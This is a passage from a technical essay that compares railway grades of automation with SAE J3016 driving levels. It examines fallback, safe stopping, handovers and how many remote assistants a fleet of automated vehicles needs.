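One reason is that the function combines two kinds of work. The first is detecting fire, smoke, a derailment or a car that has separated from the train, which sensors can do. The Office of Rail and Road requires an unattended train to detect its own derailment, apply the brakes and alert the controllers so that they can stop other trains. The second is handling calls from passengers and supervising an evacuation. A passenger who presses an alarm may have seen smoke, be having a heart attack, or have pressed it by accident. Each case needs a different response, and asking the passenger is often the quickest way to find out what has happened.

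The regulator's principles require that controllers can speak to every carriage and that passengers can call them from every carriage. When someone presses an alarm, the picture from the nearest camera must appear on the controller's screen at once. If the voice link fails in even one carriage, the train must report an emergency fault, as it would for a safety-critical failure in its machinery.

Who decides also depends on where the train is. If a passenger presses an alarm while any part of the train is still at the platform, the train stops automatically. Between stations, the train keeps running and alerts the controllers, who direct it to the next suitable stopping point, where the emergency services can reach it. An automatic stop works at a platform because help is close and people can get off, but elsewhere the controllers have to weigh the danger on board against the difficulty of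 reaching a train in a tunnel.

IEC 62267 also provides for human involvement. It covers monitoring by control-centre staff, rules for rescuing passengers and removing stranded trains, and manual operation as one of the safeguards on the train. The European edition, CENELEC's *EN 62267:2009* (2009), has an annex on the role of the control centre. A GoA4 train runs unattended, but the railway still employs people to deal with events that the automation was not designed to handle.

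This arrangement has to make up for having no attendant on board. An attendant can calm passengers within a minute or so, while a recovery team may have to cross the city. The Office of Rail and Road asks for an evacuation plan that keeps control and gets people out promptly at least as effectively as staff on board would. It requires the plan to include timings but sets no maximum time, so the operator has to show that the plan meets this standard.

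### Physical measures

The system can take responsibility for preventing collisions at GoA3 largely because fences and platform doors keep most obstacles off the track. These barriers remove most of the need to recognise pedestrians as a driver does, and a camera that could recognise every one would be hard to design.

**Platform doors** stand between waiting passengers and the track and open together with the train's doors. If an object blocks either set, the regulator's principles forbid the train to move, even on a human command, until the object is gone and all the doors are closed and locked. IEC 62267 also permits open platforms if they have detection systems that perform some of the same functions.

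**Intrusion detection** covers the other ways onto the track. The control centre must receive an alert whenever someone uses an official access route to the track, and an operator may not keep running unattended trains where it knows that a person is on the line. Automatic running normally stops in an area before track workers go near the trains.

Interlocking, which is much older than automatic driving, links the controls of points and signals so that nobody can set them in an unsafe combination. For example, a signaller cannot clear a signal for one train while the points ahead would send that train into the path of another. A GoA4 system therefore doesn't rely on each train to detect a conflicting route.

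The system or the staff can also establish what IEC calls a zone of protection around an incident. No train may run in this zone. Passengers walking beside a stalled train need this protection because the next train could hit them. In hazardous situations, IEC allows trains to leave the zone, because holding a second train next to a fire, for example, would put more people in danger.

Platform doors cannot stop a tree from falling on the line or a maintenance crew from leaving a tool behind. The Office of Rail and Road therefore asks for onboard obstacle detection where safety requires it and it is reasonably practicable, with a range that increases with the train's speed. If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, the operator must run a train the length of the line, without passengers or under a driver, before automated service resumes. This run checks that the track is clear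 and, in effect, that the line is back inside its operating envelope.

### Nominal, degraded and emergency operation

IEC 62290 covers nominal mode, degraded modes and emergency situations together in its general system requirements. In nominal mode, the equipment works and trains follow the timetable. In degraded modes, some equipment has failed or conditions have worsened, and the aim is to keep trains moving under special procedures. In an emergency, people are in danger, and protecting them takes priority over the service.

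The regulator's principles allow degraded operation after an incident. Once a competent person has declared the line fit, the first unattended train may run in a restricted configuration, slowly enough for its obstacle detector to stop it in time. The principles also let controllers respond to a station emergency by holding trains short of the station or sending them through without stopping, so that no more passengers arrive there.

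A railway can enter a degraded mode even when all its equipment works. For example, leaves or ice can make rails slippery and lengthen braking distances. The principles require an unattended system to detect this and alert the controllers, who must have procedures ready for it. In the terms used for cars, railways have treated both leaving the operating envelope and a component failure as reasons to change mode.

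A degraded situation can also become an emergency without a second fault, because the safety of a halted train depends partly on how long its passengers will tolerate the wait. If they lose patience and force a door, the system must alert the controllers so that approaching trains can be stopped, and the electrical supply must be discharged. Neighbouring trains may then be stuck as well.

### What changed in 2025

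IEC published the third edition of Part 1 in April 2025. The three significant technical changes it lists all concern the equipment around the control system. IEC revised the diagram of this equipment, removed items for which the series has no requirements, and added new ones such as the train-washing machine. The edition keeps the five grades and still defines each one by how staff and system share responsibility for the basic functions.

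Some smaller changes between the two texts matter more for the fallback. The 2025 IEC text replaces the 2014 edition's "driver" with "train operator", defined as someone on board who is in charge of driving the train or "able to drive it for degraded situations". The GoA3 attendant, who normally does not drive, now fits the definition.

IEC also added the "non-stopping area", which a train may enter only if it can clear it completely. A system that always stops trains at the first sign of trouble could otherwise leave passengers in a place that is hard to evacuate. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the new edition of Part 2, adds a function for managing such areas and another for shutting the service down progressively. It deletes the functions for stopping a train en route and monitoring passenger emergency calls, but the underlying duties may remain, because IEC moved some requirements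 from one function to another.

The 2025 edition also requires trains to report their own positions and makes trackside equipment optional, whereas the 2014 edition allowed a line to use either method to locate trains. If a line has no trackside backup and a train stops reporting, staff may have to locate it before they can move anything near it.

IEC also changed the scope slightly. It dropped level crossings from its list of guideway features, which fits better with a track closed to road traffic. It removed the sentence excluding lines run under specific railway regulations, and it now presents the series mainly as a baseline authorities can use when they invite bids.

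### The grades on open track

Main-line railways have adopted the grades but lack the closed guideway. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) keeps the definition almost word for word. According to a note in its *Grade of Automation* (2023), it removed the words "Urban Guided Transport" to fit main lines. Without those words, the definition no longer assumes the fence, the platform doors or much else that made the original allocation workable.

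For main-line railways, EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023) is more specific about the system's functions and separates automatic driving from protection. EUG is a group of railways that use Europe's common signalling system. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, while the European Train Control System (ETCS) provides the ATP and authorises every movement. ATO may drive only where ETCS is guaranteeing safe movement, and EUG does not count ATO as safety-critical. A fault in the driving software should therefore cause a delay or a stop by ETCS, not a collision with another train.

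The European Train Control System (ETCS) does not protect trains from animals on the track. At GoA2 the driver still watches for obstacles and people, so a lack of fencing matters less. At GoA3 and GoA4 the system must do this, and the ERTMS Users Group (EUG) assigns the task to automatic train operation (ATO) and unspecified "external systems". European rules have included a common specification for GoA2 since 2023, but the EUG offers its GoA3 and GoA4 requirements for information only while development continues.

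Europe's Rail's design for the higher grades of automation adds a perception component that imitates what the driver sees and a processing module that imitates how the driver behaves in an incident. Metros can do without much of this because barriers keep the track clear. The processing module is the more ambitious of the two because it would automate part of the emergency work that IEC 62290 allows control-centre staff to keep. EUG's table likewise assigns emergencies at GoA4 to ATO and external systems, without mentioning staff.

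A main-line grade can also change during a trip. If staff start to drive a GoA3 or GoA4 train, EUG counts it as GoA2 when automatic driving is still available and as GoA1 when it is not. The grade therefore describes how the train is running at that moment. Figures for incidents "at GoA4" could miss part of a failure if their compilers reclassify the train as soon as a person takes over. The grade also depends on qualifications, since a GoA4 train may carry staff as long as none of them is competent to operate it.

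Europe's Rail tested prototypes for the higher grades on one pilot train on the Kopidlno line in the Czech Republic. The tests showed that components from different suppliers could work together and provide basic functions in selected scenarios. They did not establish that such trains are safe enough for service, which the partnership plans to assess in larger trials. The partnership also tested two configurations for remote driving, in situations including passing an unprotected level crossing and reacting to an obstacle.

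## One obstruction under both standards, and the case against levels

Suppose a large dark object lies in front of a driverless taxi on a city street, and a similar object lies in front of a driverless metro train between two stations. Neither machine can identify the object in front of it. The taxi is using a Level 4 feature whose ODD includes the street, the train is running at GoA4, and all the equipment on both vehicles is working.

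| | Level 4 car | GoA4 train |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects the object? | The ADS | The system, through sensors on the train or along the track |
| Who stops the vehicle? | The ADS | The system |
| Who decides when it restarts? | The ADS, possibly with a remote assistant's advice | An authorised person, under British rules |
| Who protects it while it stands there? | Nobody in particular | The signalling, which holds other trains back |

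The two columns are much alike until the vehicle has stopped. The main difference before then is that a sensor at a platform edge or an access gate may alert the railway's control centre before any train arrives, while the car has to detect the object by itself.

SAE International treats stopping for an object while inside the ODD as ordinary driving, so the car has not performed a fallback and is not in a minimal risk condition (MRC), even though it is standing still in a traffic lane. J3016 sets no time limit after which the ADS must perform a fallback, so a car could wait in its lane for many minutes and still be driving normally under the standard's definition.

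A remote assistant may end the wait, as in SAE International's example of the empty bag. It is less clear who decided to restart, because the assistant is supposed to give advice but in that example gives an instruction to proceed. Under J3016, the ADS still counts as having performed the whole driving task, even if the bag turns out not to be empty.

On the railway, Britain's regulator requires an authorised person to clear the train to continue. The IEC 62290 allocation does not include this rule, so another country could in principle leave the restart to software.

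While the train waits, the signalling does not permit any following train to enter the track it occupies. A stopped car has no such protection. The ADS can switch on the hazard lamps, since signalling to others is part of the driving task, but each driver behind has to notice them and stop. The officers running the traffic break on Interstate 280 were doing roughly the job that railway signalling does automatically.

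### What each scheme leaves out

J3016 names three "primary actors": the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. The road and its owner matter only as conditions in the ODD. If a city put sensors on a street to warn cars of debris, the ADS's task would be easier but its level would not change. IEC 62290, by contrast, includes trackside equipment in the system it divides up.

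The two standards also divide the work differently. J3016 breaks driving into parts, but from Level 3 upwards it assigns them all to the ADS together and the fallback to a single party. IEC 62290 assigns each function separately, so a railway can let the system keep trains apart while a person deals with smoke in a carriage. J3016's method makes it easy for the person in the driver's seat to know what to do, but it assigns nobody to protect a stopped car, because J3016 doesn't count that as part of driving.

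Only the railway scheme includes a control room in the allocation itself. SAE International's J3016 lists "fleet operations", including managing emergencies, providing remote assistance and dealing with the police on the vehicle's behalf. But it lists them only as activities that running a fleet "may include", and no level requires them. This is reasonable because J3016 also has to cover a family car that parks itself and has no fleet behind it. However, it means that a robotaxi can be Level 4 whether or not anyone is available to respond to a call.

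### Older ways of dividing the work

Engineers were dividing tasks between people and machines long before J3016. In 1951 Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better, so that designers could give each task to whichever suited it. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, instead ranked how much say a person keeps over a decision. At point 4 of their ten-point scale, the computer recommends an action. At point 5 it acts if the person approves, at point 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time, and at higher points it acts without asking.

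This scale separates two cars that could both be at Level 4 under J3016. A car at point 5 would propose to drive over the bag and wait for the remote assistant to agree. A car at point 6 would drive over it after, say, ten seconds unless the assistant objected, which is much more dangerous if the assistant is busy or the connection has dropped.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that a machine may take over different stages of a task to different degrees. In an essay for ERA, Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center lists their four stages as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the bag example, the car's cameras gather the information, a person works out what the object is, and the ADS moves the car. Either the person or the ADS might decide what the car should do. J3016's levels and the railway grades both reduce such an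 arrangement to one number.

### A ladder of progress

In 2012, two years before the first edition of J3016, the US Defense Science Board reported that people often misread levels of autonomy as steps of increasing difficulty and tended to assume that a vehicle operates at only one level. Critics say companies and journalists have misread J3016 in the same way, treating Level 5 as the natural destination. The critics argue that this directs money towards more capable cars and away from better maps, road equipment and connections between vehicles.

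Level 5, the end point of the scale, may not even be reachable. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that he was not sure the industry would ever achieve it, and *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) does not expect it in the coming decades.

SAE International replies that the numbers are only names and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. The 2021 edition of J3016 heads its definitions "Level or Category". But readers naturally take a sequence from 0 to 5 as a ranking, and SAE International encourages this by saying in its own history of J3016 that the committee adapted the German levels partly by describing distinctions that provide for "a step-wise progression".

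Specialists can slip into the same reading. Koopman (2021), in *Vehicle Automation Modes emphasize the responsibilities of a self-driving vehicle user*, wrote that higher numbers indicate "more capable" technology, although he was proposing an alternative to the levels for public use. A simplified version of the proposal, PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, is more carefully worded. It associates higher numbers with more control authority and adds that they don't necessarily mean more safety.

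A single level can also cover very different vehicles. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport have both been called Level 4. SAE International, which wants a level quoted together with its ODD, says it combined the two in a single scale "for simplicity". *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* keeps the levels but makes each the first part of a longer code that also covers country, road users, road type, weather and how ready the technology is. One weather code, for example, covers day and night driving on dry or wet roads but excludes ice, snow and fog. The full code would help engineers compare features, but few passengers would learn to read it.

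### Human work out of sight

A car with nobody in the driver's seat may still depend on remote assistants, dispatchers, mechanics and crews who collect it when it gets stuck. None of them affects its automation level, and neither does a test driver in a prototype. City officials who hear that "Level 4" cars are on their streets could easily underestimate how many people keep them running.

Railway grades have a similar problem, since "unattended" refers only to the train. Brandenburger argues in the ERA essay that main-line railways will need human staff even at GoA4. He compares automation to a job in which the last 20 to 30 percent takes most of the effort. For trains, that part includes lost ATP protection, poor object detection, faults that are hard to diagnose and sports fans forcing the doors. The percentages are illustrative, but the list fairly describes where people still do the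 work. He also warns against making a person legally responsible for the machine's actions.

J3016 defines the remote assistant and the dispatcher and lists the tasks of fleet staff. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which SAE International published for the standard's tenth anniversary, says that J3016 began by fixing technical terms and later expanded to recognise human roles. That is true of the definitions, but people usually quote only the level, which leaves those roles out.

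Koopman would address part of this by classifying vehicles by what their users are responsible for. He offers his modes as a complement to J3016, which he would leave to engineers. His classification is probably more useful to someone about to get into a car, because it starts with what that person has to do. But it would not by itself show how many remote staff a robotaxi needs.

### What Level 3 asks of people

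Experiments have tested how well Level 3 users take over, but human-factors researchers have also raised an objection to Level 3 that needs only a short calculation.

Suppose the ADS issues a takeover request and switches itself off after a set time, whether or not anyone has responded. Let *p* be the probability that the user takes over, *a* the benefit if they do, and *c* the harm if nobody is driving. The expected value of this design is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. If the ADS instead keeps control until the user takes over, and tries to reach an MRC if they don't, with benefit *b*, the expected value is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

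The second design is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever some users fail to respond and an attempted stop is better than a car with no driver. A button for refusing the request would capture part of this gain. Pressing it would signal the ADS to stop the car, but a sleeping user would not press it.

The calculation assumes that users respond equally often under both designs, but people who know that the car will stop by itself might take requests less seriously. If the probability of a response fell from *p* to *q*, the advantage would shrink by (*p* − *q*)(*a* − *b*), assuming that a user's takeover is worth more than an automatic stop. Switching off at a deadline would be the better choice only if responses fell by a large amount or the automatic stop were very poor.

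The researchers concluded that the 2016 edition of J3016 lacked a level between 3 and 4 for a car that asks for help and stops itself if none comes. The 2021 edition largely fills this gap, because in it SAE International describes such a car as Level 4 if it can always stop itself. However, a car with no last-resort stop still fits the definition of Level 3, and this design has the worst result in the calculation.

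*Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) adds that mixing features of different levels in one car gives the driver more states to keep track of and less certainty about which one the car is in. SAE International expects the owner's manual to explain each feature's limits, which seems inadequate when the driver has only a few seconds to act.

### When the best division of work changes

Who should act may also depend on the situation. If the car slows down as it issues a takeover request, the user has more time and may be less likely to panic, so more users will probably respond. This is an improvement if the user would handle the emergency better than the ADS, but it makes things worse if the ADS would have handled it better. The better choice could differ between an alert driver on an empty road and a drowsy one in heavy traffic, but a feature's level is the same for both.

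Some researchers therefore propose that the person and the machine share control during the handover. For example, both could apply force to the steering wheel, with the machine's share declining as the driver regains a feel for the road. Brandenburger proposes a simpler arrangement for railways, in which the automation runs the train and calls remote staff when it reaches its limits.

In the ERA essay, he reports early results, mainly from his own doctoral research, which suggest that staff in this role have a more balanced workload and less fatigue than a GoA2 driver. His chart shows the direction of the effects but not exact scores. The results also suggest that adding automation while keeping the driver in the cab can make the job worse, and that moving the person to a remote post with a different job may improve it.

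J3016 can accommodate some of this, such as a gradual handover at Level 4. It has no level for continuously shifting responsibility, because SAE International deliberately made the levels mutually exclusive. I would not count this wholly against the standard, because a driver who has to act within seconds needs to know who is responsible, and a percentage share would not make that clear.

### Whether a taxonomy answers for its uses

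Defenders of J3016 generally argue that it only classifies features and doesn't prescribe what to build. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) called the levels "descriptive rather than normative". *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) says some criticism is reasonable but calls the levels "a very solid basis" that is better improved than replaced. Sheridan, whose 1978 scale started much of this literature, has written that it may be impossible to turn such taxonomies into useful tools for designing systems.

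This defence works well against the demand for flexible allocation, which is really a demand for a design method. It also defends J3016 against the objection to Level 3, because a classification has to cover bad designs as well as good ones, and removing Level 3 from the list would not remove the cars. The objection still applies to manufacturers who build a Level 3 car without a last-resort stop and to regulators who permit one. The UN rules of 2026 do not use the numbered levels.

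The defence is weaker on the numbered ladder of levels, because SAE International says J3016 is for more than classification. Its stated purposes include providing a framework for technical requirements and settling the scope of laws, and it is meant to be useful in "media, and public discourse". Since the committee writes partly for journalists, it has some responsibility for how they will read a scale from 0 to 5. Still, a reader who knows the ODD can correct for the numbering.

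The objection about hidden human work is the strongest, because it concerns what J3016 describes rather than how people use it. City officials can know a robotaxi's level and full ODD and still not know who will authorise a stopped car to move, who will warn the traffic behind it, or whether the company has anyone on duty to do either.

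## When stopping is the least risky choice

Whether stopping is the least risky choice depends on where the machine is, what is moving around it and how long it will stand there. Engineers design many machines to stop when something goes wrong, because a stationary machine can't run into anything, but other vehicles can still hit it and it can block an ambulance.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

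A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state when it fails, while a fail-operational system must keep working for a time after a failure. A lift can be fail-safe, because brakes that grip its rails leave the passengers stuck but unhurt. A car's steering has to be fail-operational, at least until the car has stopped.

Engineers have used these terms loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that some authors call a system fail-operational if it works normally after a fault, while others use the term for a system that keeps just enough function to reach a defined state. The researchers propose stricter definitions that separate full from reduced performance.

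| After the fault, the system is | Still safe? | Still doing its job? | At full performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Either | Either |

Each label applies only to a particular combination of faults. In one example, two electric motors steer a car, and a faulty motor stops applying force so that it can't oppose the other. The faulty motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor can provide all the force needed, and fail-degraded if it can steer the car safely but with less force.

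The limp motor is harmless only because another motor is still steering. Similarly, a halted car depends on the drivers behind it to notice it and go round. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) argues that the usual fallback assumes the surroundings will adapt, and lists public incidents in which they could not. Stopping can also endanger the machine's own passengers, as when a train catches fire in a tunnel.

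Even a fail-safe car needs some fail-operational parts, because it has to see, steer and brake until it stops. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* tests whether enough capability would survive a fault, both overall and in each direction around the car. For example, a car that has to pull over to the right needs a working view to the right, however well it can see ahead. Only designs that pass both tests are compared on cost. In the preprint's invented example, removing parts outright brought little benefit, but the best design that moved or combined functions cut modelled lifetime costs by 5.55%.

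### Comparing the harms

A machine that notices it has left its operating envelope has four options. The least risky is the one with the lowest expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Harm includes injury to anyone affected, such as a patient whose ambulance can't get past the machine.

| Option | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Halt here | *B* + *rt* |
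| Halt somewhere better | *M* + *r′t′* |
| Continue with reduced capability | *kd* |
| Hand over to a person | *pG* + (1 − *p*)*L* |

*B* is the expected harm of braking to a halt here, *r* is the expected harm per minute of standing here, and *t* is the number of minutes until the machine moves off or someone removes it. *M* is the expected harm of driving to the better place and stopping there, and *r′* and *t′* are the values of *r* and *t* at that place. *k* is the expected harm per kilometre of driving with reduced capability, and *d* is the number of kilometres. *p* is the probability that the person takes over in time, *G* is the expected harm if they do, and *L* is the expected harm if they don't, in which case the machine usually halts later and with less room.

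Suppose waiting in a motorway lane causes 1 unit of harm per minute and waiting on the shoulder causes 0.1. Getting a damaged car to the shoulder causes 5 units more than stopping it in the lane. If the wait is the same in both places, moving is better when the wait exceeds about 5.6 minutes (5 ÷ 0.9). A car that someone can restart in two minutes should therefore stay in the lane, while one that needs a tow truck should move. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the best choice can depend on how quickly help will come, information the car may not have when it has to choose.

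All this assumes that the machine notices the exit. Let *n* be the probability that it does, *H* the expected harm of the option it then chooses, and *U* the expected harm if it drives on unaware. The expected harm per exit is

*nH* + (1 − *n*)*U*.

If *n* is 0.9, *H* is 1 and *U* is 20, the total is 2.9. Halving *H* with a much better halt reduces the total only to 2.45, while raising *n* to 0.95 reduces it to 1.95. However, a more sensitive detector will also give more false alarms, each of which may cause an unnecessary halt.

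For a safe halt to be a good fallback, these terms have to be favourable, which gives five conditions:

- The machine notices the exit (*n* is close to 1).
- It can reach a safe stopping place (*M* and *r′* are low).
- Something protects the stopped machine and the people around it (*r′* stays low while it stands there).
- Someone can recover it (*t′* is short).
- Many machines don't need help at once, which would lengthen *t′* for all of them.

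The last four items on the list can partly make up for one another. For example, a poor stopping place matters less if help arrives within a minute. Nothing else on the list makes up for a machine's failure to notice that it has left its operating envelope. Methods for noticing this matter most for learned controllers, whose envelopes are hard to specify.

### How a handover uses up the room to halt

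A machine that waits for a person to take over keeps moving in the meantime. If it travels at speed *v*, waits for a time *T* and then brakes at a deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of

*vT* + *v*²/(2*a*).

Suppose the fallback user has 10 seconds to respond and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but not violent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would add this braking rate to a table on the fallback in the UN rules.

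| Speed | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 520 m |
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |

Suppose the car detects a closed lane 300 m ahead. At 60 km/h it can wait the full 10 seconds for the user to take over and still stop with almost 100 m to spare. At 130 km/h it would reach the barrier in 8.3 seconds. To stop in time, it would have to start braking within 3.8 seconds, which may be too soon for someone who was reading to take over. With 300 m of warning, the car can give the user 10 seconds and still stop only if it is travelling at about 84 km/h or less.

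Slowing down during the wait helps more than stronger brakes would, because at 130 km/h the car travels more than two-thirds of the total distance during the wait. If it brakes gently at 1 m/s² as soon as it issues the takeover request, it needs about 396 m in all. That is almost 130 m less, but still more than a 300 m warning allows.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the "inevitable failure set" as all the states from which no steering or braking can prevent a failure. No fallback can help a machine that detects a problem only after entering this set, and a machine can also enter it by waiting too long for a response to a takeover request. If the car at 130 km/h can brake harder than 4 m/s² or swerve, it enters the set somewhat later than 3.8 seconds after detection.

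Their review recommends combining two kinds of planner. A reactive planner responds after it detects that something has gone wrong. A proactive planner prepares for several possible outcomes, for example by approaching a junction slowly enough to stop if another car turns across its path. For a handover, this would mean slowing down before it is clear whether anyone will respond.

The boundary also depends on how much risk is acceptable. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) draws it by distance and speed for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and adds that there is no common definition of acceptable risk to base it on.

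### Reaching a safe stopping place

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that takes a vehicle from the start of its fallback to its minimal risk condition (MRC). Let *x*ₖ be the state of the car at step *k*, including its position and speed. Zheng and colleagues define a manoeuvre as valid if there is a finite step *K* such that *x*ₖ is safe at every step up to *K* and is an MRC at every step from *K* onwards. The car must therefore reach an MRC eventually, avoid harm on the way and be able to stay there.

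The definition depends on a sound list of the states that count as a minimal risk condition (MRC), but the review finds that engineers rarely link their lists to the definitions regulators use. Many methods also assume that other drivers follow the traffic rules. If they don't, the manoeuvre may itself cause a collision.

*Clothoid Curve-based Emergency-Stopping Path Planning with Adaptive Potential Field for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) rules out stopping places that a nearby vehicle might drive into or that lie in a restricted area. The path must also be long enough for the car to brake. These rules address the danger of a crash while stopping, but not how long the car will stand there or whom it will block.

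*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) examines when a faulty car in a line of automated vehicles should brake if it has to park on the shoulder. The car can start braking in its lane or wait until it has left the lane. Braking early means the car is moving more slowly when it has to change course, but it also slows the vehicles behind.

Other designs account for the loss of the planner itself. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) uses three layers. The car first continues with its last good plan, then switches to a fail-safe path if that plan is no longer suitable, and makes an emergency stop if the assumptions behind the fail-safe path no longer hold. The emergency stop skips the checks that the software applies to the other layers, so it has to be simple and reliable. In simulation, the layers prevented collisions even when one component gave unsafe commands,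 but the researchers wrote the test scenarios by hand.

A vehicle may have to make an emergency stop without sensing its surroundings. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) shows the risk of stopping this way. The vehicle it analyses follows another along a motorway's hard shoulder, and its "Safe Halt" mode does not perceive its surroundings. If the vehicle failed to stop in this mode, it could drift into a lane full of trucks or hit someone standing beside a broken-down car.

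Software that can plan a stop may still carry it out badly. *SafePlanner* (2026), which tests the planning software of automated vehicles, lists an emergency stop that failed, a pull-over target that kept changing, and pull-overs that failed because of an obstacle or a junction. In another case, a car running Baidu's Apollo software stopped near a stop sign and could not set off again. The software makes a car stop by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and it never removed this one.

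A machine may also be unable to stop from its current state. A walking robot in mid-stride can't simply freeze, so *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains one component to stop the robot and another to estimate whether it still can. Well before an emergency, this estimate could help the robot avoid movements it can't safely interrupt.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* applies the same idea to roads. If the connection fails while a remote operator is guiding a car through a construction site outside its ODD, the operator can't control the car, and the automated driving system (ADS) may be unable to perform a proper manoeuvre because it was not designed for the site. The preprint therefore proposes that a vehicle should operate, with or without remote help, only where a dedicated system can bring it to an adequate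 MRC. This is the most convincing of these proposals because it establishes before the trip whether the vehicle can reach an adequate MRC. But it would also keep cars out of many of the places where remote help is most useful.

### Protecting the stopped machine

A halting car is in danger before it stops. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in its lane, with an ordinary driver behind. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city street, and varied the following driver's reaction time and how hard the first car braked.

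| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions when the first car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

The ranges come from two models of how people brake. In the simpler one, both cars in the harder-braking test slow at the same rate, so at equal speeds the driver behind avoids a crash only if the gap in seconds is at least as long as their reaction time. The 49% figure therefore means roughly that half the scenes had someone following less than two seconds behind. Many drivers follow that closely and usually avoid a crash because they can see why the car in front might brake, but they can't see that a car has lost its connection.

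These percentages are not crash rates for real traffic, because many scenes show the same two cars a moment apart, and the simulation leaves out how often connections fail and how often another car is close behind. Brettin and colleagues claim only that the danger is too large to ignore, which their results support. Gentler braking reduces this danger but lengthens the stopping distance, which makes the car more likely to hit something in front.

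The risk to a stopped car depends mostly on the speed of the traffic around it. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, consider a motorway lane the worst place to stop and the hard shoulder usually the least risky. In a town, where the car stops makes less difference, because traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stopped cars. Even a good shoulder may become unsafe if the traffic changes, and a car there has no equivalent of the signalling that protects a halted train.

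### Recovering the machine

Most work on minimal risk manoeuvres ends when the vehicle stops, but Kröger and Brettin ask whether a remote operator should then leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or have it limp to a better place. They collected nearly 30 reasons why a car might have halted and worked through the possible sequences of events for five of them in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people.

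Whether to move a halted car depends partly on why it stopped. If it stopped on the shoulder because of heavy rain and the rain has ended, it is inside its operating envelope again, but rejoining fast traffic from a standstill may be more dangerous than waiting. If it stopped in a lane because a part failed, the operator has a strong reason to try to move it to the shoulder. But the connection could drop on the way, the damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, and its movement could surprise drivers who expect it to stay still.

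Sometimes both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car in this position should not have been driving there, even if it was able to, and that its ODD should exclude such roads. They also found sequences in which the car would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits, which raises the question of whether someone needs to monitor it continuously. Their examples come from discussion and include no measured risks, so they show which decisions an operator might face but not which choice is best.

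ISO 23793-1, an international standard on these manoeuvres, requires a person to be involved before a vehicle resumes its trip, according to Kröger and Brettin. This resembles the British rule for unattended trains. German rules go further and require a vehicle to be removed immediately if its "risk minimal state" endangers traffic. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that this is contradictory if taken literally, because a car in such a state always poses some risk. Still, the fallback is unfinished while the car is in the way, and the rule reflects that.

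### When many cars need help at once

A company can recover one stopped car quickly if somebody is free to help. Suppose the company has 2,500 cars and 70 remote assistants, each request takes one minute, and a car stands still until it gets an answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives slightly fewer assistants per car, with about 70 on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026.

The number of requests has to be an assumption. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American companies how often people intervene, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

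| Requests per car per hour of driving | Cars moving | Assistants busy | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,460 | 41 | almost none | almost none |
| 2 | 2,100 | 70 | 330 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 1,400 | 70 | 1,030 | 15 minutes |
| 6 | 700 | 70 | 1,730 | 25 minutes |

If each car makes one request an hour, it drives for 60 minutes and then gets help for one minute. At any moment about one car in 61 is getting help, which keeps 41 assistants busy. The fleet reaches its limit at about 1.7 requests per car per hour, when all 70 assistants are busy all the time.

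Beyond this limit, the assistants can answer only 4,200 requests an hour, or 70 a minute. The number of moving cars falls until their requests match that rate, which happens at 700 cars if each makes six requests an hour. Of the other 1,800 cars, 70 are getting help and 1,730 are waiting. A car that joins the queue waits about 25 minutes, then drives for ten minutes on average before it has to ask again.

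If the rate jumped from one request an hour to six, nearly half the fleet would be standing still within ten minutes. In the earlier motorway example, stopping in the lane was the better choice only if the wait was shorter than 5.6 minutes. A shortage of assistants can therefore make stopping the worse choice, even when the car and the road haven't changed.

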